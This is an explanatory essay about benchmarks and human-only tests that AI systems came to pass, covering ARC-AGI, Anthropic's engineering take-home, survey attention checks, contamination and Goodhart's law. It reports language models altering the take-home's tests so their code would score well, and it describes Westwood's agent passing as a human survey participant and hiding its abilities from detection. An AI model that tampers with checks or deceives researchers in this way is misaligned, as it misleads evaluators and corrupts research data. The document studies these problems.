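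Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough and argued that no amount of extra computation would have taken GPT-4 that far. But OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training tasks, which the rules allowed. The foundation had not tested a version without that training, so it could not tell how much the training had helped. The following April, OpenAI released a different version of o3, which scored 53% at its medium setting.

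Whether machines beat ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024 depends on the human baseline. Chollet and colleagues write that o3 passed the "nominal" baseline, but that the foundation had no official human average for the hidden tasks. The only two people who had tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%, well above o3. ARC Prize lists Claude Fable 5 at 98.5% on 9 June 2026, so machines had passed that stricter standard by then at the latest.

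The score also leaves out most of what Chollet set out to measure, because it counts correct answers but not the work that went into them. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency. That comparison concerns cost, while Chollet's formula concerns information, but it shows how much a percentage of correct answers can leave out.

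### ARC-AGI-2 and the human average

ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025 with the same format and harder rules. Most tasks in the first version used a single transformation. The new ones combine several rules, repeat a rule so that each step depends on the last, or change how a rule applies according to context. In one task, the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured shapes, and fit each into the hole of the same shape. Chollet and colleagues intended these combinations to defeat brute-force search.

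The foundation also tested people properly this time. In a conference room, 407 participants from many occupations tried candidate tasks for a fee and a $5 bonus per correct solution. Technical experience, mathematical background and self-rated skill at puzzles made no clear difference to their performance. The foundation kept a task for the evaluation sets only if at least two people had solved it. On those tasks, people solved test grids in 66% of attempts.

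That gives ARC-AGI-2 two human baselines. A model needs 66% to match the average participant and 100% to match all the participants combined. In May 2025 no model scored above 3%. The winner of that year's contest reached 24% with a small model trained partly on artificially generated puzzles, and a harness raised Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 31% to 54%. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had scored 89.2%, and on 17 November GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%. Models have therefore beaten the average participant, but none has yet solved every task.

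There is good evidence that preparation accounts for some of this. Models receive each grid as numbers, and the foundation's prompt mentions neither ARC nor the colours that people see. But when Gemini 3 Deep Think worked on a task, it described the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. The model had evidently learned from a lot of ARC material. That doesn't mean it had seen the private tasks, and *ARC Prize 2025* adds that nobody can say how much the familiarity helped.

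*PotARCin* (2026) tests whether a model that has worked out the rule in an ARC-AGI-1 task can also apply it in closely related tasks, as a person who had understood the rule presumably could.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its scoring rule

In 2019 Chollet criticized his original format for giving the test-taker too little chance to experiment. ARC-AGI-3, released on 25 March 2026, replaced static grids with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can use at most five keys, an undo button and a mouse click. The first level teaches the basic mechanics without text, and later levels combine them with new ones. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, so the player cannot rely on cultural knowledge.

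The foundation also changed how it protects the puzzles, making only 25 of the 135 games public. The private games are harder and deliberately use different mechanics, so that developers gain less from training on the public ones. Altogether, 486 people tried 414 candidate games. Some games that met the foundation's minimum of two complete solutions were still hard for people. Only two of fourteen players finished one public game, while all ten finished another.

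The score for each level is the square of the model's efficiency relative to people, so a few extra moves lower it sharply. If the human baseline is 20 moves, a model that takes 25 gets 64% for the level, and one that takes 40 gets 25%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the levels have weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. A model that matches people on the first two levels, takes twice as many moves on the third and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or 25%, for the game.

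The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* lists scores at launch of 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 0.26% for GPT 5.4. The table shows how the best score rose after launch.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.26–0.37% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
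| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

The July result was already a qualitative change. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model completed five public games that no earlier model had beaten.

### Two harnesses

The rise from 30% to 99.95% overstates the model's improvement because the harness changed too. The September score comes from a harness built on OpenAI's own features, which preserves the model's reasoning between moves. With ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. The July scores date from before the foundation began reporting results for both harnesses, so the comparable rise is probably from 30% to 63%.

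At the launch, the foundation had rejected custom harnesses for its official ranking. Its staff had tested one from Duke University with Claude Opus 4.6. The harness raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game, but on another the model scored 0% with or without it. The staff concluded that scores achieved with a hand-built harness mostly reflect the ingenuity of whoever built it. Chollet argued that a truly general system should not need special help with a new task, because ordinary people don't.

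This is a good argument against a harness that contains hints about the games, but OpenAI's contains none. It only lets the model keep its earlier thoughts. People remember why they made their last move, so OpenAI's harness is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, though the standard harness is fairer between developers because it treats every model alike. With OpenAI's harness, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort, even with reasoning turned off, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard one. The model's lower scores with the standard harness were therefore largely due to losing its earlier thoughts.

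Harnesses made a large difference before September too. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes a harness that has the model write a small program to predict what each move will do and correct the program whenever a prediction fails. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 13.3% on the 25 public games without it and 85.1% with it. But results on the public games are weak evidence of general ability. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) cautions that GPT-5.6 Sol was released after those games were public and may have been trained on them. The foundation keeps public-game scores off its official ranking for similar reasons. To illustrate the problem, it cites a program that scores 100% on those games by replaying human moves.

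### A human baseline that moved

The foundation changed the human baseline within weeks of the launch. At first, a model had to match the second-best human player of a game. The new baseline is the median number of moves among players who completed the level. The foundation also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that excellent results on other levels can make up for one poor level.

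ARC Prize gives sensible reasons for the changes. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could rule out the shortest solution, so the old baseline partly rewarded luck. The foundation estimates that the changes moved scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI. Every model scored below 1% when the changes were made, so nobody could have made them to help a particular model pass the benchmark.

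The effect could be larger for a model close to human level. Suppose the second-best player completes a level in 40 moves and the median player in 50. A model that takes 50 moves gets 100% under the new rule but would have got 64% under the old one. The change probably did not determine GPT-6 Astra's result, because the model used on average 51.7% fewer moves per level than the median player. In this example that would be about 24 moves, well below both baselines.

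The new baseline is also harder to match than "median" suggests, because it excludes everyone who failed to complete the level. A model that only equals it has still done better than most people who tried the level.

The April revision of the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, which uses the new baseline, gives different launch scores, with Claude Opus 4.6 first at 0.50% and GPT 5.4 at 0.20%. The new scoring can only raise a model's score for the same moves, so it cannot explain why GPT 5.4 fell from 0.26%. These differences are too small to show which model was better.

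### The expectation that people would stay more efficient

The designers had expected machines to need far more trial and error than people, and therefore more moves, even after they learned to finish the games. The evidence at the time supported this. The winner of a 2025 preview contest scored 12.58% with a program that learned which actions changed the screen and then explored as many of them as it could.

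The expectation proved wrong within six months. GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize now describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern in which a leading model, once it understands a game's mechanics, usually plays about as efficiently as a person. Programs that search by brute force still need many more moves.

One reason may be that the score counts only moves. A model can consider hundreds of possibilities before it presses a key without lowering its score, though this costs money. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, while the foundation paid participants about $13 per game before bonuses. People were therefore still far cheaper, even though machines made fewer moves. If the designers had scored cost instead, people would still be ahead, but the test would have measured the price of computation as much as the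 ability to learn.

### General progress or preparation for the test

The rise from 0.26% to 100% could mean that models became better at learning unfamiliar things in general, or that developers prepared them for games of this kind. ARC-AGI-3 records every move, often with the model's reasoning, so observers can examine how a model won or lost.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recordings from the months when scores were still below 1%. The models often noticed what a key did but could not work out what it was for. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 learned within six moves that it could rotate a container and pour paint, but it never combined these actions to copy the target picture. The models also mistook new games for old ones, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted moves following the wrong rules. Sometimes they won a level by luck and then applied a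 false theory to the next one.

In GPT-6 Astra's recordings, by contrast, the model wrote compact notes in its own shorthand to track where objects were, how they affected one another and which steps remained. In a separate setup that let it run code, it built tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, then added rules for combat and later for moving patrols. It used another program to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. The earlier models lacked these abilities, which would be useful well beyond these games.

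The recordings are weaker evidence than they appear, because the examples in ARC Prize's analysis come from public games, which had been available for months before the model's release. A model that had practised on thousands of invented games would also keep tidy notes and test its predictions. The score is better evidence against memorization, because it comes from private games with different mechanics. But the foundation has to send those games to developers' servers to test their models, which carries a small risk of leaks.

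Models that mistook ARC-AGI-3 games for Tetris and Breakout in the spring had probably not trained on many games like these, whereas Gemini 3 had already learned ARC's colour code. Preparation therefore seems to explain more of the success on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. General progress is the better-supported explanation for the early gains on ARC-AGI-3, but the recordings cannot show how much special training contributed by September.

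Results across the three versions also show that a model can do well on the static grids of the first two without having a general ability to learn simple new tasks that people find manageable. In November 2026, Thinking Machines' model Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, above the average participant's 66%, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

The clearest way to separate the two explanations would be to test models on another new format that no developer has seen. The best models scored at most 3% in the early tests of ARC-AGI-2 and below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch. If they have become better at learning in general, their first scores on the next format should be much higher. In 2024 Chollet proposed a similar standard for artificial general intelligence, saying it would have arrived once nobody could create tasks that are easy for regular people and hard for AI. The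 foundation is considering how its next benchmark could test open-ended innovation and self-improving AI. Ordinary people do not find those things easy, so such a benchmark could be valuable without being a human-only test.

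## Hiring tests and survey checks that machines came to pass

People built CAPTCHAs, detectors and the ARC puzzles with machines in mind, but most tests in everyday use have nothing to do with machines. Employers set exercises to rank job applicants, and researchers put trick questions in surveys to catch people who aren't reading. For a long time, the designers of these tests hardly had to consider whether a capable program might take them, because no such program existed. Once one does, the test becomes human-only even though nobody designed it that way. Its users still treat a good score as information about a person, which is justified only as long as machines fail the test.

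Hiring tests and survey checks are a borderline kind of human-only test, because nobody chose their tasks for being hard for machines. Machines happened to be unable to pass them at first.

### An exercise for performance engineers

The best-documented example is Anthropic's take-home test for performance engineers, who make programs run faster on the chips that train AI models. Tristan Hume, the engineer who designed the test, published its history in January 2026 as *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*. More than 1,000 applicants have completed the test since early 2024, and Anthropic has hired dozens of them.

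Hume wrote a simulator of an imaginary chip similar to those used for AI. Applicants receive a program that runs correctly on this chip but slowly, because it does one thing at a time. They must rewrite it to do the same calculation in fewer clock cycles, the chip's basic units of time. The chip can carry out several instructions in one cycle and apply one instruction to many numbers at once, so a good solution keeps all its parts busy. In the published version, the program moves 256 values through 16 rounds of steps in a branching tree, 4,096 steps in all. The slowest starting code takes about 36 cycles per step, and the fastest solutions take about a quarter of a cycle per step.

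Applicants worked at home, at first with a four-hour limit, and could use AI tools as they would on the job. Hume expected a problem that long to be too hard for AI to solve completely. The test therefore depended on applicants being able to do things AI could not, even though it allowed them to use AI.

The test seems to have predicted job performance well. The top scorer in the first batch soon worked around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch, and the team hired several of its best engineers straight from university because of their scores. These are a manager's recollections rather than a study, but they explain why Hume wanted to keep the test.

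### Two versions and the models that beat them

An applicant who can use AI can submit the model's solution whenever it is better than their own, so the model's score becomes a floor. The employer can still rank applicants who score above it, but learns almost nothing about the rest.

By May 2025, more than half of the applicants would have scored higher by handing the whole task to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hume then tried an early version of Claude Opus 4, which beat almost everyone's four-hour result. The test could still identify the few strongest applicants, but it had lost most of its value before any model matched the best of them.

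For the second version, Hume started the problem at the point where Opus 4 had begun to struggle. He also cut the time limit from four hours to two, mainly because the longer sessions were hard to schedule. This version lasted several months, until he tested an early copy of Claude Opus 4.5. The model reached the passing score in under an hour, then stopped because it wrongly concluded, as most people do, that the chip's memory allowed nothing faster. When Hume told it what cycle count was possible, it found the trick, and after two hours it had matched the best human result.

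That session was an unfair comparison because Hume gave the model a hint that applicants didn't get. The human record wasn't purely human either, since its holder had relied heavily on Claude 4. A further trial in a harness that gave the model more computation confirmed that it could beat people within two hours. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* announced that the model had scored higher than any previous candidate, and a footnote explained that the method selected among several attempts. Using several attempts hardly matters to an employer, because applicants can do the same.

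### Puzzles unlike the job

Some of Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI tools. He thought a ban would be hard to enforce, and he wanted applicants to work as they would on the job. Others suggested passing only applicants who clearly beat what Claude could do alone. But people spend about half of the two-hour test reading and understanding the problem, so an applicant trying to steer Claude would always be behind it, and the best strategy might be just to watch.

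Hume first tried a harder problem from his own work, rearranging data on a chip without causing memory conflicts. Opus 4.5 found a shortcut he hadn't thought of. After he blocked that shortcut, the model solved the problem when given more time to think. He concluded that he had picked a poor problem, because engineers on many platforms had struggled with it and the model had plenty of relevant training data.

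For the third version, Hume therefore made deliberately strange puzzles based on Zachtronics games, in which players write programs with a tiny, awkward set of instructions. Applicants must solve each puzzle with as few instructions as possible. They get no debugging tools, so Hume can also judge how well they decide what tools to build. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle he gave it, and colleagues who knew the puzzles less well than he did could outperform it on the full set.

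Unlike the original test, which resembled the job, the new puzzles resemble almost nothing an engineer does. Hume wrote that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have". Early scores matched the quality of applicants' past work, which is encouraging, but their later performance would be stronger evidence.

Anthropic does not appear to have published any later model's result on the third version, so it is unknown whether a model has beaten it. There are two reasons to doubt that it would still be too hard for models. Hume checked it against Opus 4.5, and several much stronger models have appeared since. ARC-AGI-3 also relied on unfamiliar rules, and those rules held models back for only a few months.

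Rieseberg (2026), another Anthropic manager, writes in *Hunger beats tenure* that in October he stopped giving applicants small coding challenges. The challenges had been a weak but useful predictor of success on his teams, but Claude is now better at them, and his most effective engineers succeed regardless of how they do on such tests. Supervising applicants in person would solve Hume's problem, which was that he could no longer tell whose work he was looking at, but it would not help Rieseberg, because the skill the challenges test no longer predicts who will do well.

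### The retired test as a public benchmark

Before the take-home exam was public, Anthropic also used it as an internal benchmark for new models, as it mentioned in its announcement of Opus 4.5. In January 2026 it released the retired test as an open challenge with no time limit, along with a list of model scores. It invited anyone who got below 1,487 cycles, Opus 4.5's best result at launch, to send in their code and a résumé.

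Other people soon used the test for their own purposes. The developer Prithvish Baidya recounts that George Hotz, whose company makes the machine-learning software tinygrad, used tinygrad to reach 1,340 cycles and offered an interview to anyone who could beat that with good code. In *Solving Anthropic's Original Performance Take-Home with OpenEvolve*, a programmer writing as dmytro tested a competitor's model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, by having it repeatedly alter the best programs found so far. It reached 2,160 cycles in about half an hour for $3, then barely improved in two more hours.

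The investment firm Paradigm now hosts a public leaderboard for the challenge. Its page *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge* lists several newer models for reference. The table combines Paradigm's figures with those that Hume published. Fewer cycles are better, and the second version of the test started at 18,532 cycles.

| Cycles | Model | Conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,164 | Claude Opus 4 | Many hours in a harness | Hume |
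| 1,990 | GLM 5.2 | One 3-hour run | Paradigm |
| 1,790 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Ordinary session, about equal to the best human in 2 hours | Hume |
| 1,579 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 hours in a harness | Hume |
| 1,548 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Many more than 2 hours in a harness | Hume |
| 1,487 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours in a harness | Hume |
| 1,404 | GLM 5.2 | 48 hours of repeated attempts | Paradigm |
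| 1,378 | Claude Opus 4.8 | One 3-hour run | Paradigm |
| 1,363 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Many hours in an improved harness | Hume |
| 999 | Claude Fable 5 | One 4-hour run | Paradigm |

Paradigm warns that its figures come from single runs and may not be reproducible. Even so, 999 cycles is about 27% below Opus 4.5's best result.

That result casts doubt on the advantage people had kept. In January, Hume reported that the fastest human solution, written without a time limit, was substantially better than Claude's best. Anthropic (2026) withheld the exact number from the notes it published with the test, so outsiders cannot check whether that solution is below 999 cycles, as it would have to be to still beat Fable 5. The task may also favour machines more as scores improve. According to *Anthropics Compiler Challenge*, solutions near 1,000 cycles require choosing and scheduling instructions together,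 so success depends on searching a vast number of combinations well.

Opening the test to everyone also made tampering a bigger problem than it had been when Anthropic's own staff reviewed the submissions. On the first day, every submission below 1,300 cycles was invalid because a language model had altered the tests to make the problem easier. For example, a model might treat the simulated chip's single active core as a bug and switch on more cores. Paradigm responded by running each program on nine fresh sets of random inputs and scoring it by its worst result. It also isolates the submitted code from the scoring.

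### Attention checks in online surveys

An attention check is a survey question that anyone who reads it should get right, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer. Researchers use these questions to filter out careless participants and simple scripts. They had long assumed that coherent answers came from a person paying attention.

The political scientist Sean Westwood argues in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025) that this assumption no longer holds. He built an agent on OpenAI's o4-mini, a small reasoning model. One part reads each survey page and enters the answers, with realistic reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. The other part chooses the answers, using an invented person's age, education, income and other details, and a record of its earlier answers. Westwood gave the agent 20 kinds of attention check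 from the research literature, 300 times each. It made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%.

Filtering survey participants with attention checks can increase the share who are AI agents, because some people fail the checks and agents like Westwood's almost never do. Suppose 5% of 1,000 participants are such agents and 90% of the people pass. Filtering would leave 855 people and about 50 agents, raising the agents' share from 5% to 5.5%.

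Some researchers have tried the reverse, using tasks that are easy for a language model and hard for most people, such as writing FORTRAN code or quoting the US Constitution exactly. Westwood's agent declined these tasks 97.7% of the time, much as Turing expected a machine to hide its skill at arithmetic. This result is less impressive than the 99.8% on attention checks, because Westwood had adjusted the agent's instructions until it did well on this type of question and had made no such adjustments for the attention checks. He also left one weakness uncorrected. The agent named 75% of US state capitals correctly, which he considers unrealistically high for a typical person.

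Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing a survey from a link doesn't show that an agent can go undetected on a survey platform. Platforms such as Prolific follow each participant's account over time, check devices and look for unusual patterns across surveys. They also criticize Westwood for withholding his code, which prevents others from checking his results. PNAS, which had published his study, rejected the reply in May 2026. One of the reply's writers works for Prolific and another used to advise the company, but the objection is sound. Westwood acknowledges that an attacker would have to create accounts and get them selected for surveys.

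A later study by Prolific tried to measure how often this happens. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific's detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies. On a 13th platform, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, it flagged around 16% of 400 responses. Most of the flagged responses were poor, which suggests they came from old-fashioned scripts rather than chatbots, since chatbots given the same survey outperformed people on nearly all measures.

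In trials, the detector had caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and flagged none of 124 completed by people, but the AI surveys came from only five systems, and an agent built to evade the detector might get past it. Westwood declined to join the study and points out that Prolific has a financial stake and hasn't let outsiders test the detector. The low figure is still the best available evidence that few agents were taking these surveys. People who lie to get paid are probably the larger problem. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a worldwide trade in survey accounts and evidence that many apparent bots were people abroad who spoke little English.

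A low average rate is less reassuring for political polls, because an attacker could concentrate agents on one survey. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 biased agents would have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US election. The polls had about 1,600 participants on average, so 1% would be about 16 agents. He now wants platforms to verify that participants are real people, according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026).

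### Benchmarks that nobody planned

Westwood also ran some of his questions on nine other models, which turned his survey checks into a small comparison of AI systems. A hiring test is even better suited to comparing models. Anthropic's take-home already had automatic scoring, a wide range of possible results and a record of how more than 1,000 people had done, which benchmark designers usually have to pay for.

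These cases count against the idea that machines pass a test sooner because people target it. Westwood's agent passed the attention checks with general instructions, and Hume doesn't mention any training on the take-home. But both tests required skills close to those developers had been working hard to improve, namely coding and following instructions. Machines can therefore come to pass a test that nobody tried to make them pass, and a count based only on famous AI challenges would miss such cases.

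## Why the tests fall

There are no reports of a developer training a model specifically to pass survey attention checks, yet Westwood's agent passed them almost every time. The models that passed the Winograd Schema Challenge, however, had trained on tens of thousands of similar sentences. A machine can pass a test because developers trained it for that test, because it became more capable in general, because someone found a way around the task, or because the test measured the wrong thing. The reason determines how much we can infer about the machine's other abilities.

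### Four routes to defeat

A model trained for a particular test does much better on the puzzles its developers prepared it for than on new puzzles that require the same ability. The Winograd test is an example.

General progress makes unrelated tests fall at about the same time, even when developers haven't prepared their models for any of them. Anthropic's take-home exam for engineers probably fell this way. Greg Burnham, head of benchmarking at Epoch AI, describes three such waves in an Epoch AI podcast. Around the time of GPT-4, models could suddenly do most simple question-answering tasks. Models that reason at length then saturated several mathematics benchmarks, and later coding agents began to complete tasks that benchmark designers had thought were hard.

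Some of the best evidence of general progress comes from tests that models pass before the public has seen them. In MirrorCode, a benchmark built by Burnham's colleague Tom Adamczewski, an AI system has to recreate a program without seeing its source code. The system can read the documentation and run the original program on inputs it chooses. Models could do many of the early tasks before the benchmark was released. In one, they recreated a text-formatting tool with about 16,000 lines of code, which Adamczewski guesses would take an experienced engineer several weeks. But the tool's source code is public, so models may have learned from it during training.

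Paying people to solve CAPTCHAs is a workaround, because the script gets in without any program solving the puzzle. A workaround is hard to spot from the score alone. It can be identified from a record of what the machine did, or from a sharp drop in the score once the test's owner blocks the shortcut.

Correcting a test's flawed questions or scoring changes the result even though the machine stays the same. Eugene Goostman's supposed pass in 2014 depended on a 30% pass mark that Turing never set. Errors can also make machines take longer to pass a test. SWE-bench Verified is a set of software problems for AI to fix. Akhtar and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that many of the tasks models often failed had automatic checks that rejected correct solutions.

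### Test questions in the training data

Developers can train a model for a test without meaning to. They collect training text from the internet, where the questions and answers for many benchmarks are published, and the model may memorize some of them. Researchers call this contamination. Akhtar and colleagues cite an estimate that about 4.7 million benchmark samples had reached GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In another study they cite, researchers removed parts of test questions, and GPT-4 and Claude filled them in with suspicious accuracy.

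Suppose a model could answer 60% of a test's questions without having seen them, but has memorized the answers to a random fifth of them. It will score 20% + 80% × 60% = 68%. Eight extra points could change the order of a leaderboard, but contamination on this scale could not explain a rise from near zero to human level. The usual check for contamination is to compare the model's score with its score on newly written questions of the same difficulty.

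Keeping the questions secret stops a model from memorizing them, but it can still learn the format, as Gemini 3 did with ARC's colour code. The OpenAI report on SWE-bench Verified also found that scores increasingly reflected models' exposure to the software projects the tasks came from. This exposure raised scores, while faulty checks in the benchmark lowered them.

### Goodhart's law and its four forms

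Goodhart's law goes back to the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways this can happen. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal but can observe only a metric related to it. For a test, the regulator is whoever relies on the scores, the metric is the score, and the goal is usually to assess an ability.

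In the regressional form, a score is the sum of ability and noise, so choosing the highest score also selects for luck. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model, each of which would answer 80% of all possible questions correctly. On a test with 400 questions, their scores will have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the best of the 20 will score almost 84% on average. If the developer announces only that version, it will look nearly 4 points better than it is. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this form as seemingly the easiest to deal with, since someone who knows how noisy the scores are can correct for it.

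The extremal form occurs when a relationship that holds in ordinary cases breaks down in unusual ones. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind exceeds the speeds it was built for. The designers of the Winograd challenge relied on a link between resolving pronouns and common sense. That link holds among people, but language models were far from the cases in which anyone had observed it. *Embedded Agency* notes that this form is harder to anticipate because the change can be sudden.

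Causal effects arise when the regulator changes the score in a way that does not advance the goal. The plainest example is a teacher who alters students' grades. A less obvious one is a teacher who trains general test-taking skills, after which scores on two previously correlated tests may become less correlated. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar problem with models that grade answers. Informative answers may tend to be both good and long, so the grader learns to reward length, and selecting for high grades then produces longer answers that are no better.

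The adversarial form requires a second party that knows the metric and has different aims, such as script operators trying to get past a CAPTCHA. Incentives can also create such a party. In one story, possibly a legend, people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. The 2022 paper on graders describes this form as unlikely in its experiments, because the models were too weak to manipulate a metric strategically. More recent models have at least tampered with tests, as some did in invalid entries to the public version of Anthropic's take-home exam.

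The regressional, extremal and causal forms of Goodhart's law can occur even when the test-taker isn't adversarial. Selection is enough to produce the first two, and the causal form requires only an intervention by the regulator. The adversary can also be the developer, who works against the test's owner by deliberately training on leaked questions to win a prize, even if the model has no aims of its own.

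Aiming at a score can be useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these the weak and strong versions of Goodhart's law. They proved that which version applies depends on how often the metric and the goal differ by a very large amount. If such differences are common enough, raising the metric can make the outcome worse. For example, the humanizers that change names and numbers in a text get it past detectors but make it less accurate.

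Goodhart's law does not explain why tests fall to general progress. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as one that optimization causes, and when a model becomes better at everything, its score and its ability can rise together. The test may then still measure ability accurately, but it fails as a way to keep machines out. That use relies on only people passing, and capable machines can pass even if nobody optimized them for the test.

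### The study of 60 benchmarks

Famous tests are a biased sample, so Akhtar and colleagues chose benchmarks mostly by fixed rules. They reviewed 61 reports that major developers released between January 2022 and November 2025, which used 190 benchmarks in total. They kept text-only benchmarks that had clear scoring and current leaderboards and appeared in at least five reports. They then added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps. A team of 23 researchers recorded the properties of the final 60, which were between 1 and 114 months old.

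Of the 29 benchmarks that showed high saturation, 14 had an index of at least 0.9. Most of the study's 60 benchmarks are ordinary ones, not human-only tests, so it mainly provides evidence about saturation rather than defeat.

The study's index, exp(−R²), depends on the standard error of the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, s₁ and s₅. For a test with n questions, that standard error is

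√[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) ÷ √n]

Suppose a test has 400 questions and the two scores are 95% and 90%. The effective number of questions is √400 = 20, so the standard error is √[(0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 20] = 0.083. R is then 0.05 ÷ 0.083, or about 0.60, and the index is about 0.695, just below the threshold for high saturation.

Using √n instead of n makes a large difference. The usual formula would divide by 400 instead of 20, giving an R of 2.7 and an index below 0.001. The best model would be significantly better than the fifth by a standard test, yet the study's index puts this benchmark at the edge of high saturation. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise hardly ever count as saturated.

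Their checks show that the choice affects the headline number. They sorted benchmarks into five saturation categories, and only 18% stayed in the same category when they used the full number of questions. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about whether nearly half are saturated.

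The table shows five of their examples.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth, in points | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 |

On MATH-500, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, so there was little left to measure. LiveBench has a higher index, but the best models scored only about 79% on it, and Akhtar and colleagues consider it stagnant rather than solved.

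The formula also assumes a score that averages over questions, and they warn that other kinds of scoring need their own error estimates. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) nevertheless applies the same formula to seven writing benchmarks that cover work such as stories and poems. An index for these benchmarks deserves more caution, since there is usually no correct story to compare a model's story with.

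### What predicted saturation

Age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation when the study considered all the properties together. On its own, the age trend is weak. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, a difference that was not statistically significant. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls the trend suggestive but not evidence of a law of benchmark ageing. The study took a single snapshot, so it cannot show when each benchmark became saturated, and its selection rules excluded old benchmarks that developers had already stopped reporting.

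The effect of test size is partly built into the index. If the imaginary test had 1,600 questions and the same scores, its index would fall from 0.70 to 0.48, although the models would be no further apart. This doesn't make the finding wrong, because a longer test can detect smaller differences. But adding questions makes a test more precise without necessarily making it harder for machines.

Akhtar and colleagues found no benefit from keeping test questions private, but they had too few private benchmarks to support that finding. An earlier draft counted 8 among the 60, and the newer text counts 4. With 8, the study would probably miss the effect even if privacy halved the share of saturated benchmarks. If there were only 4, all of them could remain unsaturated by chance about 6% of the time. Private questions also mainly protect against contamination, so they would not prevent general progress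 from saturating a test.

In the study, benchmarks with more citations were more saturated, but after adjusting for age the correlation was 0.22 and no longer statistically significant. How often a benchmark appeared in developers' reports made no clear difference either. These results count somewhat against the idea that a test falls sooner when it attracts attention and developers target it. But the study covered only about 50 benchmarks, so it could have missed a modest effect. Nearly all of those benchmarks were also already prominent, and measuring the effect of targeting properly would have required obscure ones for comparison.

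Age also complicates two other apparent patterns. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were 16 months newer on average. The 40 benchmarks with documented problems, such as wrong answers or contamination, were more saturated than the other 20, but they were also about 21 months older. Multiple-choice and open-answer tests showed no meaningful difference in saturation.

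Expert-written benchmarks looked more durable than others of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues named ARC-AGI as one that had stayed unsaturated despite long exposure, but models have since saturated its first version. The team's June 2026 conference slides instead use that version as an example of how a breakthrough can end stagnation. This history suggests that years of low scores are not good evidence that a test will last.

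Akhtar and colleagues also recommend updating benchmarks regularly, but their data offer little support for this. They cite Dynabench and BIG-Bench as tests that resist saturation, but neither was among the 60 benchmarks they studied. They excluded BIG-Bench because it lacked current leaderboard data. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, which are updated, both had high saturation indices. Updates may still help by limiting contamination, but the study cannot show how much.

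### CORE-Bench after its scores levelled off

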